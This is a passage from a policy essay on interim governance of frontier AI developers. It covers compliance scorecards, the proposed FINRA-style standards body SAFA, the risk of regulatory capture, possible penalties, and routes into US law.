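| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Anthropic's score for protecting model weights shows how the method works. This commitment has three indicators:

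1. **Storing the weights securely.** Anthropic described measures designed to protect its weights, including controls that require two people to act together. It got the point.
2. **Detecting insider threats.** Anthropic's safety policy indicated that it had a programme for this. It got the point.
3. **Limiting access to staff who need it.** The policy described tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic got no point.

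Two points out of three is 67%, the same score as OpenAI and Microsoft. Wang and colleagues give Palantir 0% in their text, which makes the average 17%, but 100% in their table of scores, which makes the average 23%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights without saying so. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and companies have a good reason to keep their security measures secret, because the details could help thieves.

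The scores can also overstate compliance. Anthropic got a point because its policy mentioned an insider-threat programme, but nobody tested whether the programme would catch anyone. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot measure what the commitments achieved, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

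Companies' own claims of compliance need checking too. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders to find bugs, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did about each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. Such a report would take little effort and would at least distinguish companies that did nothing from those that acted without disclosing it.

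The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check, because each company had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. By December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included only ten of the sixteen original signatories, although some of the missing companies, such as Samsung, were not close to the frontier.

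Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

Developers do little better on other scorecards. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety, and none scored above a C+. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed some of the questions.

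### Who could run a protocol

A government agency can compel unwilling companies to cooperate. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. But developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public list of these choices so that the Office can see what each company decided. This would make companies easier to compare, and the Office could use its other powers when a choice looked reckless.

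In the United States, the obvious candidate is CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is poorly equipped to enforce an agreement. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. An agency run this way could clear a model or hold it back for reasons unrelated to safety, and if it published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell.

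Britain has the opposite problem, a respected testing institute with no power to compel anyone. The AI Security Institute offers to develop best practice with companies and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). A month later, a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in British rules, including legal access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous work (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

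In a public–private body, companies supply money and expertise and the government supplies legal force. Accountants in the United States largely regulated themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2002, Congress created such a body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect and discipline audit firms. The board is a private non-profit organisation overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

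The third option is a self-regulatory organisation, which the industry runs itself. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), though it relies on the government much more than its private status suggests.

### How FINRA works

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms, examines the firms and punishes those that break the rules. Fees from the firms pay for most of this work. Four features make FINRA effective, and only a government can supply two of them.

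With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must join FINRA, the only body of its kind open to it. FINRA can fine its members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest penalty, and also ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. It can also expel a firm or bar an individual broker, which normally puts them out of the business.

The fourth feature is oversight by the SEC. FINRA needs the SEC's approval for most new rules, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have closed the firm, and the court was unwilling to let a private body make the final decision. An AI body with similar power over its members would probably need similar supervision.

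If AI companies set up a body by contract, membership would be voluntary and no government agency would supervise it, so its fines and expulsions would be weaker. A developer could refuse to join, or resign when it faced a fine, and keep releasing models. Members could promise in advance to pay fines and give long notice before leaving, but an expelled company would lose only its membership. A small developer that thought a rule unfair could not complain to a government supervisor like the SEC.

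A body with few members also has more to lose by expelling one. FINRA can expel one brokerage out of thousands without damaging itself. An AI body with three founding companies would lose a third of its founders, and perhaps a third of its budget, if it expelled one.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal publicly, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was said to be writing his own memo, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published their own plans in the preceding weeks. Under all three plans, outsiders would test models before release, and a single body would set standards, certify compliance and restrict access. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals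 just agreed on one thing* reports that the three men differed on how much power Washington should have.

The White House considered a public–private regulator and drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to Li, who summarises The Information's reporting. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. The accounts are compatible, since officials may have been divided and the two executives may have strengthened the opponents among them.

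Huang and Zuckerberg both had commercial reasons to object, Huang because of chip sales and Zuckerberg because Meta would have faced a regulator designed around its rivals' proposals. But that September their companies signed the White House Accord, which created no regulator.

After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. They were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the companies had been working together on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). President Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as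 "a hoax" on 14 September, so the companies had little reason to wait for his support.

The plan for SAFA became public on 24 September. The organisation would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into working standards, and certify auditors. Turning promises into standards would address the vagueness that Wang and colleagues complain about. A standard could state, for example, what evidence a company must give that it limits access to its weights.

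The working group also discussed who should lead SAFA. The names included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Li reports that the group had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

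These people know the subject, but some would have conflicts of interest. METR already evaluates the founding companies and might apply to SAFA for certification, so Barnes could be advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies. Christiano would have ties to a company under assessment and to the government's tester. There are so few experts that SAFA could hardly avoid every conflict, but it could bar advisers from decisions about their own organisations.

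In September, the companies had also not settled the more basic questions of who could join, how SAFA would divide testing with CAISI, and how it would enforce its standards. CAISI's decline makes the division of testing more urgent, because SAFA can't rely on government tests if the government stops doing them well.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch or a chief executive, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force was already setting deadlines on some of the same subjects. The force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who knows the FINRA model well from his time as SEC chairman. Stan notes that one of Clayton's deputies is Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, who in September was openly suspicious of the companies' requests for regulation.

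The six Accord companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, probably before SAFA can certify any. If SAFA later sets strict qualifications for auditors, some companies may have to replace the firms they hired or press SAFA to accept them. The task force also has not fully defined the "key areas" that the companies' controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage.

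### Whether the leaders would write rules to suit themselves

Critics of self-regulation mostly fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Karpf thinks capture is almost certain when an industry supervises itself and a lot of money is at stake. Bank supervisors have government backing, and he expects AI evaluators without it to resemble Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

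Karpf also describes how companies could capture evaluators without bribes or threats. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one, and until then has a reason not to annoy a future employer. If evaluators are paid as well as the companies' own staff, the money will most likely come from the companies or their investors. A compulsory levy and a ban on evaluators joining companies they have assessed would reduce both problems, but a voluntary body would find it hard to impose either.

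Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Stan reports that Nick Clegg, who used to run Meta's lobbying, also criticised the laboratories' self-policing at a conference in Amsterdam. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve anything.

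Critics can object that SAFA's founders would help decide which models count as frontier models, what auditors have to check, and who may audit. These decisions could favour the founders even if they were made honestly. A company tends to think that the tests it already runs are the right ones, and if a rule requires those tests, the company doesn't have to change anything while its rivals have to build new systems.

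Supporters of an industry body argue that it would be faster and better informed. Hassabis made his proposal in July, and SAFA could be running within about six months, far sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. The companies also employ most of the people who know how frontier models fail. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% in Wang and colleagues' scores, compared with 41% for the other companies. But joining the Forum could earn a company two of the 30 points, which would account for about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The members are also mostly rich companies with large staffs to write policies.

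Older industries provide better evidence. American chemical companies set up Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. At the time the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties, so a dirty company could join for the good publicity.

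The nuclear industry did better. It founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute's inspectors grade each plant and discuss the results privately with the company's chief executive, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this system with its power to shut a plant down. The companies also knew that an accident at any plant could bring harsh rules for all of them.

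AI developers have a similar reason to fear one another's accidents, as the reaction to the Hugging Face attack showed. But SAFA so far has no insurer behind it and no regulator that can shut down a member. This is why Brookings argued after the G7 summit in June 2026 that governments should accept the industry's offer of standards but make them enforceable. That seems right, because both precedents suggest that an industry body can do much of the technical work but somebody else has to be able to punish its members.

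### What a breach could cost

A penalty has to be large and likely enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, as in the toy game of caution and racing. Five kinds of penalty do not need a new regulator.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Journalists, researchers, campaigners | Weak if customers don't care or every company looks bad |
| Lost government contracts | Government buyers | Officials can use it for political ends |
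| Costlier insurance | Insurers | Little data, and large companies can cover ordinary losses themselves |
| Lawsuits | Victims, state attorneys general | Slow, and some harms are too large to compensate |
| Loss of certification | The body that runs the protocol | Harmless unless customers or the law require the certificate |

Publicity is the easiest penalty to impose, but someone has to produce a clear verdict first. Journalists are more likely to report a finding like "Company X scored 0% on protecting its models" than a roadmap for technical controls. Publicity also hurts companies more the more they disclose, unless the scoring treats nondisclosure as a failure, as Wang and colleagues' scoring did.

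Governments can attach conditions to what they buy without new legislation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An administration could require a current safety audit in the same way. Government contracts can be large enough to matter to developers. Also in July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and $200 million is more than 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. But a company with few public contracts would lose little by refusing the conditions, and the neutrality order shows how easily a government can add demands unrelated to safety.

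Insurers could charge less to developers that pass an audit, following the nuclear industry's example. But in late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would force them to find someone willing to assess the risk. No insurer could cover a catastrophe, however, so premiums would mainly reflect smaller accidents.

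Liability would make developers pay for harm directly. The SAFE AI Act would hold them responsible when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. A victim such as Hugging Face would not have to prove that a particular employee was careless. State attorneys general can already use consumer law. In December 2025, dozens of them warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and others that chatbots' harmful answers might break state laws, and asked for independent audits that the auditors could publish without the companies' approval.

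Legislators can also offer protection from liability as a reward. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed legal protection for developers certified by approved private bodies. Companies would join quickly to get this protection, but they would also place a high value on a lenient certifier. If the certifier missed a danger, the victims would have to cover their own losses.

The value of a certificate depends almost entirely on how many customers require one. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a month from business customers, and a fifth of that revenue comes from contracts that require a certificate. Losing the certificate for three months would put $300 million at risk, which is 300 times California's maximum fine for one violation. If only 1% of the revenue depended on a certificate, $15 million would be at risk. SAFA's founders could therefore strengthen the agreement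 considerably by persuading banks, hospitals and governments to require certification in their contracts. Smaller developers would then need a fair and affordable way to get certified, so that they could compete for those contracts.

### Expiry, review and a route into law

The protocol's drafters also have to decide how it ends. An expiry date forces everyone to reconsider the terms, which are likely to become outdated in a field where a year can bring several generations of models. But if the protocol lapses before a law is ready, nothing replaces it. If it renews automatically, it may become permanent because nobody revisits it, as China's Interim Measures nearly have.

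The choice also affects how companies lobby. Companies that expect a strict law to replace a weak protocol gain from every month of delay, so they will renew the protocol and quietly oppose the law. If the protocol would end without a replacement, they gain even more by blocking the law. A better default would become stricter over time. For example, a waiting period before using a new model for AI research could start at Anthropic's 14 days and rise to 30 after a year and 60 after two, until a statute replaced it. The companies would then have a reason to help legislators finish the law.

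A company that signed voluntarily could still leave when the terms became stricter. The protocol could require six months' notice and a public explanation, which would not stop a determined company from leaving but would give legislators time to react.

The agreement could reasonably run for one year, with each company publishing a compliance report after six months, as Wang and colleagues suggest. An outside reviewer would then examine the incidents, the near misses and any rule that produced paperwork without finding faults. The agreement would end unless the signatories decided to renew it, and they would have to respond publicly to the review. A serious accident or a large jump in capabilities should trigger an early review.

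FINRA's history shows how a stopgap can become law. In the early 1930s, American securities dealers worked under an industry code that the government had approved. The Supreme Court struck down the law behind the code in 1935, but the dealers kept a voluntary organisation going. In 1938 Congress passed a law that let such bodies register with the SEC, and FINRA's main predecessor registered the following year. Membership became compulsory for nearly all securities dealers only in 1983. Until then, members could refuse non-members the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive.

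The industry built the organisation, Congress then put a public agency above it, and compulsory membership came last. AI developers may not have 45 years, but SAFA could follow the same path faster if Congress made recognition depend on open membership, independent directors and a right of appeal.

A statute can also refer to an industry standard instead of copying it. Since 1996, US federal agencies have generally had to use suitable private standards where practical. But they normally adopt a particular edition, which remains the legal requirement even after the industry body revises the standard. AI standards would need frequent revision, so it would be better to let a regulator approve updates quickly than to fix one edition in statute.

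The three federal bills of December 2026 differ in how much they leave for an industry body to do. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues report that both would rely on independent verification organisations. Auditors certified by SAFA could become such organisations. If they do, the regulator should license them itself, because otherwise the companies would in effect choose who decides whether they obey the law.

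The SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators instead. This avoids industry capture, but it would give CAISI a lot of power while it has no permanent leader. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, so California and New York could keep enforcing their own rules.

None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028. An interim protocol could cover those 18 months and expire on the day the statute takes effect. The companies could use that time to try out the Act's tests and reports, so the regulator would start with evidence about which ones work.
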